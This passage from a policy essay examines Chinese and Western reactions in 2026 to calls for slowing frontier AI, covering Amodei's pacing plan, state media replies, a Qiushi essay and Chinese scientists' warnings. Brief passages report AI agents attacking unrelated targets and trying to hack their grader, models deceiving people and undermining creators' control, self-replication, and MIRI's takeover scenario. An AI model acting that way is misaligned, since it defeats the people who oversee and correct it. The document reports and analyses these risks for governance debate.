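On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, drew a different conclusion from the same incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. The other was the behaviour of the agents that entered Hugging Face. They had acted as a fanatically devoted group, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

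Amodei's plan had three steps. First, every leading AI company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not propose to stop training models, but he thought even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to make AI safer.

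Musk, whose own company develops AI, and OpenAI head Sam Altman supported him. Altman said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

### The Chinese replies

Global Times answered the next day. Its commentary, *Targeting China's AI*, calls the essay a "Cold War playbook" and objects to three of the measures Amodei wanted: a ban on selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the output of a stronger one), and tighter security against model theft. In the newspaper's view, Amodei wanted to hold China back first and negotiate afterwards. The commentary accepts that technology could run out of control and that this danger faces all humanity, but argues that cutting China out of the AI industry would make the danger worse.

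China Daily followed with an editorial on 14 September, which Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes at length. The editorial called the proposed slowdown a "coordinated play" by the three company heads, meant to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors keen on American AI. It compared the proposal to a club that drafts its membership rules before it announces the guest list. It also argued that earlier restrictions had failed, since DeepSeek and Moonshot had built good models at much lower cost.

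The same day, Global Times published the views of three Chinese experts in an article that People's Daily reprinted as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said Amodei's position was contradictory because Amodei wanted China to cooperate but also wanted to slow it down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said cheap Chinese open models were competing with Anthropic's closed ones.

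Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, argued more broadly that technology companies have a short-term interest in making AI seem more powerful and dangerous than it is. Once people believe AI will decide the fate of nations, they treat an AI company as "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. That makes the company more important to politicians, raises its market value and puts its competitors at a disadvantage. Liu still thought people should take the long-term risks seriously.

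Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied briefly that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to People's Daily's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). But Global Times reported that he had been asked about both the call for a slowdown and Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American security, and he may have been responding more to the claim than to the call. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports a sharper reaction from the commerce ministry, which called the essay further proof that the United States seeks technological hegemony.

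On the day the Foreign Ministry and China Daily replied, TC260 released Framework 3.0, which contained its own warning about self-improving AI. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call* notes that Amodei had cited the same trend as a reason for caution. Chinese officials were therefore objecting to an American company's proposal for dealing with the danger, not denying the danger itself.

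Guo was milder on 15 September, when reporters asked him about AI experts' warnings. He said that the speed of AI's development made it "all the more important" to strengthen safeguards promptly and prevent AI from getting out of control, according to Rediff. His wording was close to that of Xi's July speech. He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions on its own. The remark could apply to Anthropic, but it contains no accusation against the company.

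Xi was due in Washington the following week, so the ministry had reason to soften its tone. Reporters had also asked different questions, partly about a supposed Chinese threat on Monday and about the dangers of the technology on Tuesday. Guo's two answers are compatible, and together they are a better guide to the official position than either one alone.

Global Times continued its criticism on 16 September. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quoted experts who saw no real difference between the company heads who wanted to slow down and the American officials who refused to. The experts thought both groups wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would slow down, because each wanted only the others to do so. The containment argument is hard to test, because if a slower pace and a faster one both count as containment,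 no US decision about the pace of AI could count against it.

### Would a slowdown protect American dominance?

The Chinese newspapers were right that Amodei wanted to keep democracies ahead of China in AI, and he had not hidden this aim. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his view that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" to the world, and explains that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes his wish to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible". The Global Times article quotes his hope that restrictions would widen the American lead significantly over three to five years.

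But the Chinese argument conflates two parts of the plan that have opposite effects on the American lead. If American companies slowed down and nothing else changed, the United States would lose some of that lead. The restrictions on chips and distillation would protect it, so the slowdown favours the United States only as part of the whole plan.

The loss might be smaller than it seems, because Chinese laboratories learn much from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China was six or seven months behind in December 2026, and would have been 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow the American companies closely. If those companies delayed releasing finished models for another six months, the models Chinese developers learn from would be roughly six months older, and the gap might hardly change. If they restricted computing power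 for research, they would lose part of their lead, but probably not all.

This gives some support to the suspicion in Beijing, since the United States could slow down and still stay ahead. But it does not show that the companies proposed a slowdown to stay ahead. An American company that cared only about its lead would do better to ask for the chip restrictions and continue at full speed.

China Daily's charge that the plan shuts China out is weaker, because the plan's third step is coordination with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of coordination, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause, though Amodei thought agreement on a pause was unlikely. In November he repeated the proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and welcomed the incident hotline that Xi and Trump had agreed on. China Daily's joke about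 the club still has a point, because companies in democratic countries would draw up the standards in the second step without China's involvement.

Anthropic's American critics also suspect it of commercial motives. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would help large, established companies and crush new ones. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes the opposite objection to the charge that the plan protects American dominance, and if its title is right, that charge must be wrong. A company can profit from a true warning. Self-interest is a reason to check Amodei's claims about AI, and TC260 agreed with the central one in September.

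It is not yet clear whether Ma's prediction that nobody would slow down is correct. By November, Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators, and Amodei was asking for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which would also bind Anthropic. He said the company had taken its first voluntary steps in this direction, but it is not known whether its models will improve more slowly as a result.

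The strongest argument in the Chinese case is that restrictions make cooperation harder. The New Indian Express tests Amodei's plan with a mathematical model of a two-player race, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The players' choices depend on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of AI and the uncertainty over whether there is a prize at all. In the outcome closest to Amodei's picture of the world, the leader pauses while the other player rushes to catch up. In the model, this stops when the player behind comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but cutting off its chips does not have the same effect.

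Two-player models leave out a lot, including the rivalry between companies within each country. But if this one is roughly right, what Chinese officials believe about runaway AI matters at least as much as China's supply of chips. Newspapers that dismiss American warnings as a sales pitch make a catastrophe seem less likely to their readers, while the November *Qiushi* essay probably made it seem more likely.

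### One sentence in *Qiushi*

The essay signed Qing Yuan appeared on 16 November in the journal's 22nd issue of the year. In a paragraph on the dangers of AI, Qing Yuan first discusses deepfakes of politicians, then automated attacks on city water and power systems, and then military software that could escalate a conflict by mistake. In a sentence that drew attention abroad, Qing Yuan then writes that, more alarmingly, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. Qing Yuan adds in the same sentence that during an intelligence explosion AI may develop goals that differ from what people expect, and that serious risks to human survival may even appear.

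Earlier in the essay, Qing Yuan writes that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution, and that traditional tests can't predict the limits of their abilities. Neither passage names a model or an incident. The essay follows a familiar argument in which AI improves itself, its goals drift from those of its makers, and people lose the ability to correct it. The argument doesn't involve machine consciousness.

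The sentence on survival makes up about 2 per cent of the essay (about 75 of roughly 4,000 characters). Qing Yuan gives a whole paragraph to the gap between rich and poor countries, citing World Bank figures that a few developed countries hold 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of AI venture capital. Other paragraphs cover slow negotiations, overlapping international bodies and countries that use export controls to split the AI industry.

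The warning also supports the essay's argument for the kind of global governance that China promotes. In the next sentence, Qing Yuan concludes that such risks cross borders and that no country can manage them alone. Deepfakes, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons would have been enough to make that case, so the decision to mention human survival probably reflects some real concern.

Qing Yuan offers four groups of remedies, and most of them have little to do with that danger.

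| Remedy | Examples | Likely effect on runaway AI |
|---|---|---|
| Use technology to speed up governance | Shared tools that identify risks, trace software flaws and detect deepfakes | Could help people notice dangerous behaviour earlier |
| Make rules flexible | Room for industry to experiment, safety red lines, monitoring and emergency response | The most direct remedy, but the essay does not define the red lines |
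| Narrow the gaps between countries | Computing power and training for poorer countries; talks on weapons, algorithms and data | Small |
| Begin with less sensitive subjects | Joint work on climate warnings, public health and disaster relief | Indirect, through greater trust |

The second remedy includes Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control. Qing Yuan does not propose slowing or pausing development of the most capable models, or explain how a government would recognize an intelligence explosion in time to act.

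Starting with easy subjects is sensible diplomacy between governments that distrust each other, but it is less suited to the danger Qing Yuan considers most alarming. If AI systems improve themselves quickly, governments that start with weather warnings may get to that danger too late. In the essay, Qing Yuan complains that global technical standards often take years to negotiate.

### How much weight the essay carries

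*Trump on superintelligence*, by jacquesthibs, reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. His judgement depends as much on the journal's rank as on the words. In 2025 an expert had already written on the CAC's website about AI as a danger to human survival, and Framework 3.0 also mentions threats to survival. Regulators and engineers read those texts, but *Qiushi* reaches party officials in every field.

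The byline makes the essay's authority harder to judge. A pen name signals that an institution backs an article, but it is unclear which institution, if any, uses "Qing Yuan". The essay therefore carries more weight than an article by a professor and probably less than one signed "Qiu Shi", the editorial board's pen name.

"Zhong Yan" is probably a pen name as well, since it sounds the same as the Chinese word for sincere advice. The July column is less authoritative than the essay because it appeared only on the journal's website. Discussion of runaway AI thus moved from the website in July to the more authoritative printed journal in November.

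Qing Yuan also went further than Xi, whose July speech called for measures against loss of control but did not mention human survival. Writers for *Qiushi* rarely improvise on such matters, so someone senior may have approved the stronger wording, or the editors may have considered it a reasonable extension of what Xi had said. By early December, no ministry had announced a policy based on the sentence.

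The sentence was deliberate, however. On 27 November the *Qiushi* website reissued the first part of the essay for a wider audience and kept Qing Yuan's warning about survival word for word. It credits Sheng Wei and Zhou Luming, who had also edited Zhong Yan's column in July, with planning the reissue. Part of the journal's new interest in runaway AI may therefore come from a small group of editors. An article using the same language in the *People's Daily*, under one of its senior pen names, would be stronger evidence of a change in the party's view.

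## What scientists who advise the state have said

In the autumn of 2018, the computer scientist Tan Tieniu, then deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured on AI to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most of China's laws. He told the legislators it was a misconception that robots would rule the world within 30 years and enslave people. Other scientists with access to policymakers have since said that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and a few have called for a ban on building it.

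### What Tan told the legislators

Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, distinguished specialized AI from general AI. He said specialized systems could already beat people at single tasks such as Go or recognizing faces, but general AI was "still in its starting phase" because machines were very weak at abstraction and reasoning. He called human-level machine intelligence the field's "grand ultimate goal" and said a move towards general AI was inevitable. But he blamed several past slumps in AI research on unrealistic goals, and wanted China to set goals in stages.

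Tan never mentioned the singularity or gave a date for general AI. He ended with eight recommendations, in this order:

1. Be realistic about what AI can do.
2. Strengthen original research.
3. Build chips, software and platforms that China controls.
4. Coordinate the military, government, industry and universities.
5. Train more specialists.
6. Promote shared global governance.
7. Write laws and regulations.
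8. Study the effects of AI on society.

He didn't say the order was a ranking, but his reasons suggest development mattered most to him. On research, he counted 1,325 high-quality American papers against 248 Chinese ones. On chips, he cited the US ban on sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. He wanted laws partly because a lack of them might hold back innovation. Under the last heading, he asked for research on national security, jobs, ethics and privacy, and for efforts to end the public's "misunderstanding of and panic towards AI".

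This was a fair account of the technology in 2018, before large language models. It also fits the priorities of the national plans issued before and since.

### How experts reach officials

Lectures like Tan's are the most visible way that scientists advise the state. According to Xinhua's readout of the April 2025 Politburo session, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the lecture and made "work proposals", which the members discussed. The readout doesn't include the proposals, so outsiders cannot tell which of Xi's remarks came from Zheng. The lectures are also not fully independent advice, because party staff help to prepare them.

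Committees and universities offer more regular access. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as a main channel for policy ideas in China and profiles four people.

| Expert | Position | Connection to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Computer scientist at Tsinghua; China's only winner of the Turing Award | Xi praised his work in a public letter |
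| Xue Lan | Head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Advises the State Council; chaired the science ministry's advisory committee on AI governance |
| Zeng Yi | Researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Sits on the same committee; directs Beijing's city-level AI safety institute |
| Fu Ying | Head of a security research centre at Tsinghua | Former vice-minister of foreign affairs |

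In February 2025 this group gained a joint platform, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. It links existing universities, laboratories and think tanks. When Singer and colleagues studied it that June, it had no apparent staff or budget of its own and did not test models. They thought the government backed it mainly to have a place in international talks.

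The association's Chinese and English texts differ slightly. Its English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order. At its launch, it called in English for "early warning thresholds" for AI that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. In Chinese, it asked only for early warning about such systems. A threshold is a stronger commitment, because someone has to define it and measure whether a model has crossed it.

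### The scientists who warn

Zeng briefed the UN Security Council on 18 July 2023, at the meeting where China's ambassador asked for a "stop button". The Council's official record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), lists him as an invited briefer alongside Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, so he was not speaking for China.

He told the Council that AI could cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term, according to the full text of his remarks, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023). In the short term, he said, people had no protection against AI that exploits human weaknesses. In the long term, nobody had given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect humanity, and finding one might take decades. He said existing AI systems only seemed intelligent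 and had no "I" in them, but in his view a machine could be dangerous without understanding life or death. He asked the Council to set up a working group on AI and wanted people to keep the final decision on nuclear weapons.

Yao has been just as blunt inside China. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than people. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. MIRI quotes him warning in June 2025 that large models would deceive people once they were intelligent enough.

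Both men have signed international statements, as have several colleagues. Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023. That October, Yao and Zhang helped convene the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. There have been five dialogues, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the latest.

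| Date | Statement | Chinese signatories include | Main message |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter on giant AI experiments | Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun | Pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Zeng Yi, Zhang Ya-Qin | Treat extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war |
| July 2025 | IDAIS Shanghai | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Some AI systems can already undermine their creators' control, and tend to do so |
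| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Prohibit the development of superintelligence for now |
| 2026 | IDAIS London | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Stop the spread of AI that helps with cyberattacks and biological weapons |

The London declaration is mostly about what people do with AI. It predicts that within a year, groups with little technical skill will have some of the cyberattack abilities of a state, and it treats loss of control as a later challenge. This focus is much closer to what Chinese security officials say they worry about, and governments may find it easier to agree on.

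The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* goes furthest, calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Yao and Zhang among the signatories. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter also lists a company executive called Peng Zhang. If this is Zhipu's chief executive (the name is a common one), the head of a company trying to build general AI has asked for a ban on the next step, superintelligence.

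Five months after that call, the Five-Year Plan included a directive to explore paths to general AI. Yao evidently has enough standing with the leadership to ask for a ban in public, but a ban has not become official policy.

Other senior scientists want faster work on safety rather than a halt. Huang, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but said in 2025 that it was better to build stronger shields than to blunt the spear. Logogram points out that his academy has produced little safety research. Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and ability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. His laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities, which makes his commitment more credible.

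### Doubts about language models, and nearer dangers

Zhu Songchun, who directs Beijing's institute for general AI, doubts that ever larger language models are the way to reach it. In an interview summarized in *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), he argued that China should try several routes at once, including models of human cognition and systems that learn from little data, rather than copy the American reliance on huge amounts of data and computing power. He also described the race to general AI as a contest over who controls the narrative. His own institute follows one of the routes he recommends, so he has a professional stake in the argument.

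*Stride Toward the Measurable AI Governance* (2025), from Xue's Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua, says that the gains from training on more text were shrinking and that researchers had turned to models of the physical world. But developers can also improve language models by having them practise tasks and learn from the results, so a shortage of useful text need not stop progress. A different route to general AI would not necessarily be safer, either. The report warns that highly autonomous AI already shows tendencies towards deception and self-replication.

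Zhang Bo, a founder of Chinese AI research, has stressed present harms more. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when they came close to human intelligence, but had already lost control of rudimentary ones. He meant that engineers could not explain neural networks or rely on them to behave consistently. His examples were biased algorithms and deepfake fraud. At the time, he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons.

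Zhang thinks superintelligence could be harmful, and has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops a subjective consciousness. According to Logogram, he sees a conflict between intelligence and control, because an intelligent machine needs some freedom to act. His concerns about today's models and future ones have the same technical cause. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, so he benefits if customers take either concern seriously.

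Many Chinese researchers may think an intelligence explosion is far off. A professor from China interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that when he raised the subject on Weibo, a social network, people did not think it was possible. He described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented" and mainly interested in making money. The study calls its evidence from outside the United States speculative. By late 2026, Zhipu was publicly planning a self-training system, so the professor's description no longer fits every company.

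### The governance scholars

Xue and Yao co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Xue's main concern, though, is institutions. His institute's 2025 report describes global AI governance as "superficial prosperity", with many summits and declarations but few binding rules. One reason it gives is that governments treat AI as a weapon in national competition, and so relax their rules at home and build alliances abroad. Another is that they lack a common way to measure risk. The report recommends regulatory sandboxes, and standards that developers write while the technology is still in research.

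Ji Weidong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, doubts that countries can agree on the values an advanced AI should have. In *Why AI Governance is a Marathon* (2026), a United Nations University post, he proposes "goal alignment" instead. Countries would agree that AI systems must be predictable, open to audit and controllable, and would leave wider moral questions to each society. Governments would set legal minimums, companies would build them into their products, and international bodies would make national standards compatible.

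This has appeal for China, which objects to having other countries' values written into international rules. It is also practical, since engineers in Shanghai and San Francisco can check whether a shutdown mechanism works without agreeing on ethics. The weakness is Ji's timetable. He expects law to adapt to superintelligence much as it did to the Industrial Revolution, which took decades. That would be too slow if AI began to improve itself quickly.

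### What surveys of researchers found

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023), the largest survey in this area, collected 1,032 valid responses between May and July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. About 29 per cent of the participants worked in AI research or development. The sample also included 63 scientists with honours from China's main computing and AI societies or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In the questions, "strong AI" covered both human-level AI and superintelligence.

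| View | All participants | Scientists with honours |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI should be developed | 77% | 79% |
| Strong AI poses an existential risk to humans | 68% | 72% |
| Strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans | About 69% | 69% |

Many participants must have thought both that strong AI was a danger to human existence and that someone should build it. These views can be consistent, because participants were asked whether there was a risk, not how large it was. Someone who put the chance of disaster at 1 per cent could answer yes to both questions. Participants also thought the danger was distant. Only about 5 per cent of the scientists with honours expected machines with human-level autonomy by 2030, while 21 per cent expected nothing above the level of a fruit fly.

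The researchers spread the questionnaire partly through friends and groups on WeChat, so the sample does not represent Chinese AI researchers as a whole. The same applies to *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), a survey of 566 people by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance in April 2023. About 33 per cent supported a six-month pause on either the most powerful models or all large ones, 31 per cent opposed a pause and 30 per cent thought it would not work.

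Among people who worked on large models, 46 per cent opposed a pause, but 81 per cent wanted mandatory rules on ethics and safety for every large model used in public-facing services. These percentages could have come from a group of only 70 people. Still, they are broadly in line with official policy, which is to regulate the products and keep developing the technology.

Students at the top universities seem to be optimistic too. *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, covered 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University. About 80 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm. Few were in a position to advise anyone, but some will become researchers and officials.

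### From an expert's text to an official one

Chinese scientists had written about several dangers in TC260's 2024 warning at least three years earlier.

| Danger | Paper by Huang and colleagues, 2021 | Reasons given by scientists in the 2021 survey | Safety Governance Framework 1.0, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | "Uncontrollability of consciousness" is a main source of risk | Yes | Yes |
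| Escape from human control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rivalry for resources or power | Not a main source of risk | Competition with humans for resources | AI acquires resources and seeks power |
| Copying itself | Not a main source of risk | Not listed | Yes |

The overlap makes influence plausible but doesn't prove it. All these ideas were common in English-language writing on AI, which TC260's experts could read for themselves. A closer match in time is the second IDAIS meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024, which proposed red lines against AI that copies itself or seeks power. TC260 published its warning six months later. Chinese scientists signed the IDAIS statement, but TC260 does not credit them.

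The warning about deception has a clearer origin. Yao spoke about it in June 2025, participants in the Shanghai dialogue took it up in July, and TC260 added it to version 3.0 in September 2026. The developers' own test results probably influenced TC260 more than the scientists did, because TC260 attributes its cases to industry reports, although the order of events suggests that the scientists persuaded the regulator. Yao and his colleagues may have helped make the subject respectable.

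The best-documented case is the phrase about human control. In 2021 the expert committee that Xue chaired published official ethical norms calling for AI to always be under human control. China's diplomats used nearly the same words in 2023, as did Xi in 2026. This sequence doesn't establish that Xue wrote the phrase or that Xi's speechwriters took it from the norms.

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues proposed judging the experts' influence by how seriously leaders at the next month's World AI Conference treated the most advanced models, and whether commitments followed. Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments there, at a session hosted by CnAISDA. The experts had less success with the government, whose action plan dropped the phrase about human control.

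### What MIRI chose

Foreign campaigners often base arguments on collections of such statements. MIRI published one, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, in April 2026 and revised it in July and October. MIRI's campaign against superintelligence cannot succeed without China, and it says it chose quotations that demonstrate a "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI".

Eight of the 13 entries in the October version come from Chinese leaders, diplomats and state bodies or from agreements that China joined. The other five come from experts and CnAISDA. Zeng appears in four of those five, so a reader could easily mistake his views for a broad consensus among Chinese scientists.

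MIRI quotes TC260's preface on self-improving AI but leaves out the next page, where TC260 calls innovation the "first task". It does not mention AI Plus, or doubters such as Zhu. It quotes Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who argued in April 2025 for US–China cooperation on existential risks. A month before the October revision, *Global Times* quoted Xiao in its article against Anthropic's proposed slowdown. The two positions are compatible, but a reader would need both to judge how China would respond to a proposed slowdown.

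In July MIRI introduced Xi's speech as a warning that AI "could escape human control", which was stronger than Xi's own words. It removed the phrase in October.

The collection is good evidence that Chinese leaders and scientists are willing to discuss extreme risks with foreigners, but poor evidence of how much these risks matter to them. The same caution applies to Wasil and Durgin's earlier collection of statements by Chinese and American leaders. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that Wasil and Durgin found concern about loss of control in both countries. It also notes that Chinese laboratories had not yet systematically adopted tests for dangerous abilities.

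### An approved message, or standing abroad?

These scientists do not appear to be repeating what the party wants foreigners to hear. Huang wrote about self-improving machines in 2015 and Zeng asked about existential risk in 2021, when the state had no message about superintelligence. Yao's talk of elimination in 2024 went well beyond anything Xi had said. The scientists also disagree with one another about pauses, language models and the urgency of the problem.

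Logogram thinks it plausible that some experts comment on AI safety for the prestige of joining an international class of far-sighted scientists, and considers this more likely when their interest is recent and shallow. By that standard, prestige is a fairly unlikely motive for Zeng and Huang, who took up the subject early. Yao won a Turing Award long before he warned about AI, so he had less need of the attention.

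The state's interests probably affect the experts' proposals more than their fears. When Fu introduced CnAISDA in February 2025, she called for cooperation on catastrophic risks but also defended open models against the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thinks powerful ones could be dangerous. She argued that openness makes faults easier to find. Her argument may be right, but it also suits a country whose leading companies release open models. Yao's support for a ban on superintelligence is harder to explain by the state's interests, since a ban would stop Chinese companies as well as American ones.

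## How the positions compare with the Western debate

The ban on superintelligence that Andrew Yao supported in October 2025 is one of several positions in the West, and neither the US government nor the European Union has adopted it. Other Western campaigners, executives and politicians want to slow AI down, to beat China to it, or to stop discussing superintelligence and deal with the harm that AI does now. Whether China looks cautious or reckless depends on which of these positions it is compared with.

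### Four Western positions

People who want a ban think superintelligence could kill everyone. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) represents this view with a text by MIRI, the American institute that also collects Chinese statements on AI risk. MIRI argues that an AI system more intelligent than people would pursue its own aims, would probably seek resources and control to achieve them, and would then disempower people or wipe them out, on purpose or as a side effect. MIRI wants governments to agree on a halt or strict limits while people can still switch such systems off.

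The October 2025 statement made a similar demand, and in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought it to the US Congress by introducing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to the American magazine Reason. Congress has not passed it, and by November Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. The wider cause also has supporters on the right. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, attended the same Washington assembly on keeping AI in the service of people, but that quick action in Congress seemed unlikely.

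In September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk called for AI development to continue at a controlled pace, slow enough for safety work to keep up. Hindustan Times' *‘Only control AI needs is high IQ President’* lists safety, economic growth, scientific progress and national security among their stated aims. Two days after Amodei's essay, Microsoft published a code of conduct intended to keep people in control of AI.

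Others argue that the United States must beat China to superintelligence, because whoever builds it first might dominate every other country. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire general AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the same year that a healthy lead would give the United States time to work on safety later. Amodei's plan includes a milder version of this idea, in which democracies slow down but stay ahead.

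Rendall and colleagues raise three objections to a race. The United States might lose it. The fear of falling behind might lead to war, especially if governments gave AI a part in nuclear decisions. And both countries might cut corners on safety and lose control to the machines. They doubt Aschenbrenner's plan in particular because it assumes that China would let an American lead grow without attacking, and that Washington would use the lead to work on safety.

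Some Americans want rapid AI development for its own sake, whatever China does. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto as an example. Andreessen believes that more technology can solve any material problem, and treats regulators as an obstacle to progress.

A fourth group considers talk of superintelligence a distraction. Oldenburg and Papyshev's example is the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose members want the communities that AI harms to have a say in it and to be able to refuse it. Critics of this kind see surveillance, badly paid labour and racial bias as the urgent problems. They argue that predictions of an apocalypse draw money and attention away from these problems and leave decisions to a small circle of experts. This objection is about priorities, so it could be sound even if superintelligence were dangerous.

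Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed only one text for each camp, so their analysis shows how each camp argues but not how many people agree with it. The positions also overlap. For example, someone can support both a ban on superintelligence and strict rules on police surveillance.

### Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026

President Trump's tone on AI changed during the autumn, but his policy changed much less. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He called resistance to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to CBS News, Vice-President JD Vance accepted that AI has risks but said the companies' pleas for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse".

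On 29 September Trump had lunch with nearly two dozen technology leaders. He then announced an accord with AI companies that includes internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A self-policing accord is much weaker than a law, but two weeks earlier he had said no new control was necessary.

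The same day, he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their documents. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies the new term to exactly what US law already calls artificial intelligence, a definition broad enough to include spam filters. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition. The newspaper describes the change as an attempt to improve AI's image with a hostile public. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

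On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says he opposed any form of "robust" regulation, while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) says he opposed "globalist" regulation.

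The difference matters because a president who opposed only "globalist" rules could still accept strict American ones. But in both versions Trump also rejected anything that would control and stifle the technology. He had also said on American television that he and Xi favoured some minimum limits, without defining them. Over two months, he moved from mocking guardrails to accepting company reviews and talking about careful management. In none of these statements did he commit to a binding limit on what a company may build.

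### Europe and the American states

European law does not fit neatly into any of the four camps. Oldenburg and Papyshev connect the EU's AI Act with the critics of present harms, and part of the Act does regulate AI according to where people use it. But another part covers the most capable general-purpose models, whatever their use. The EU's Code of Practice for those models, published in July 2025, names four catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; sophisticated cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

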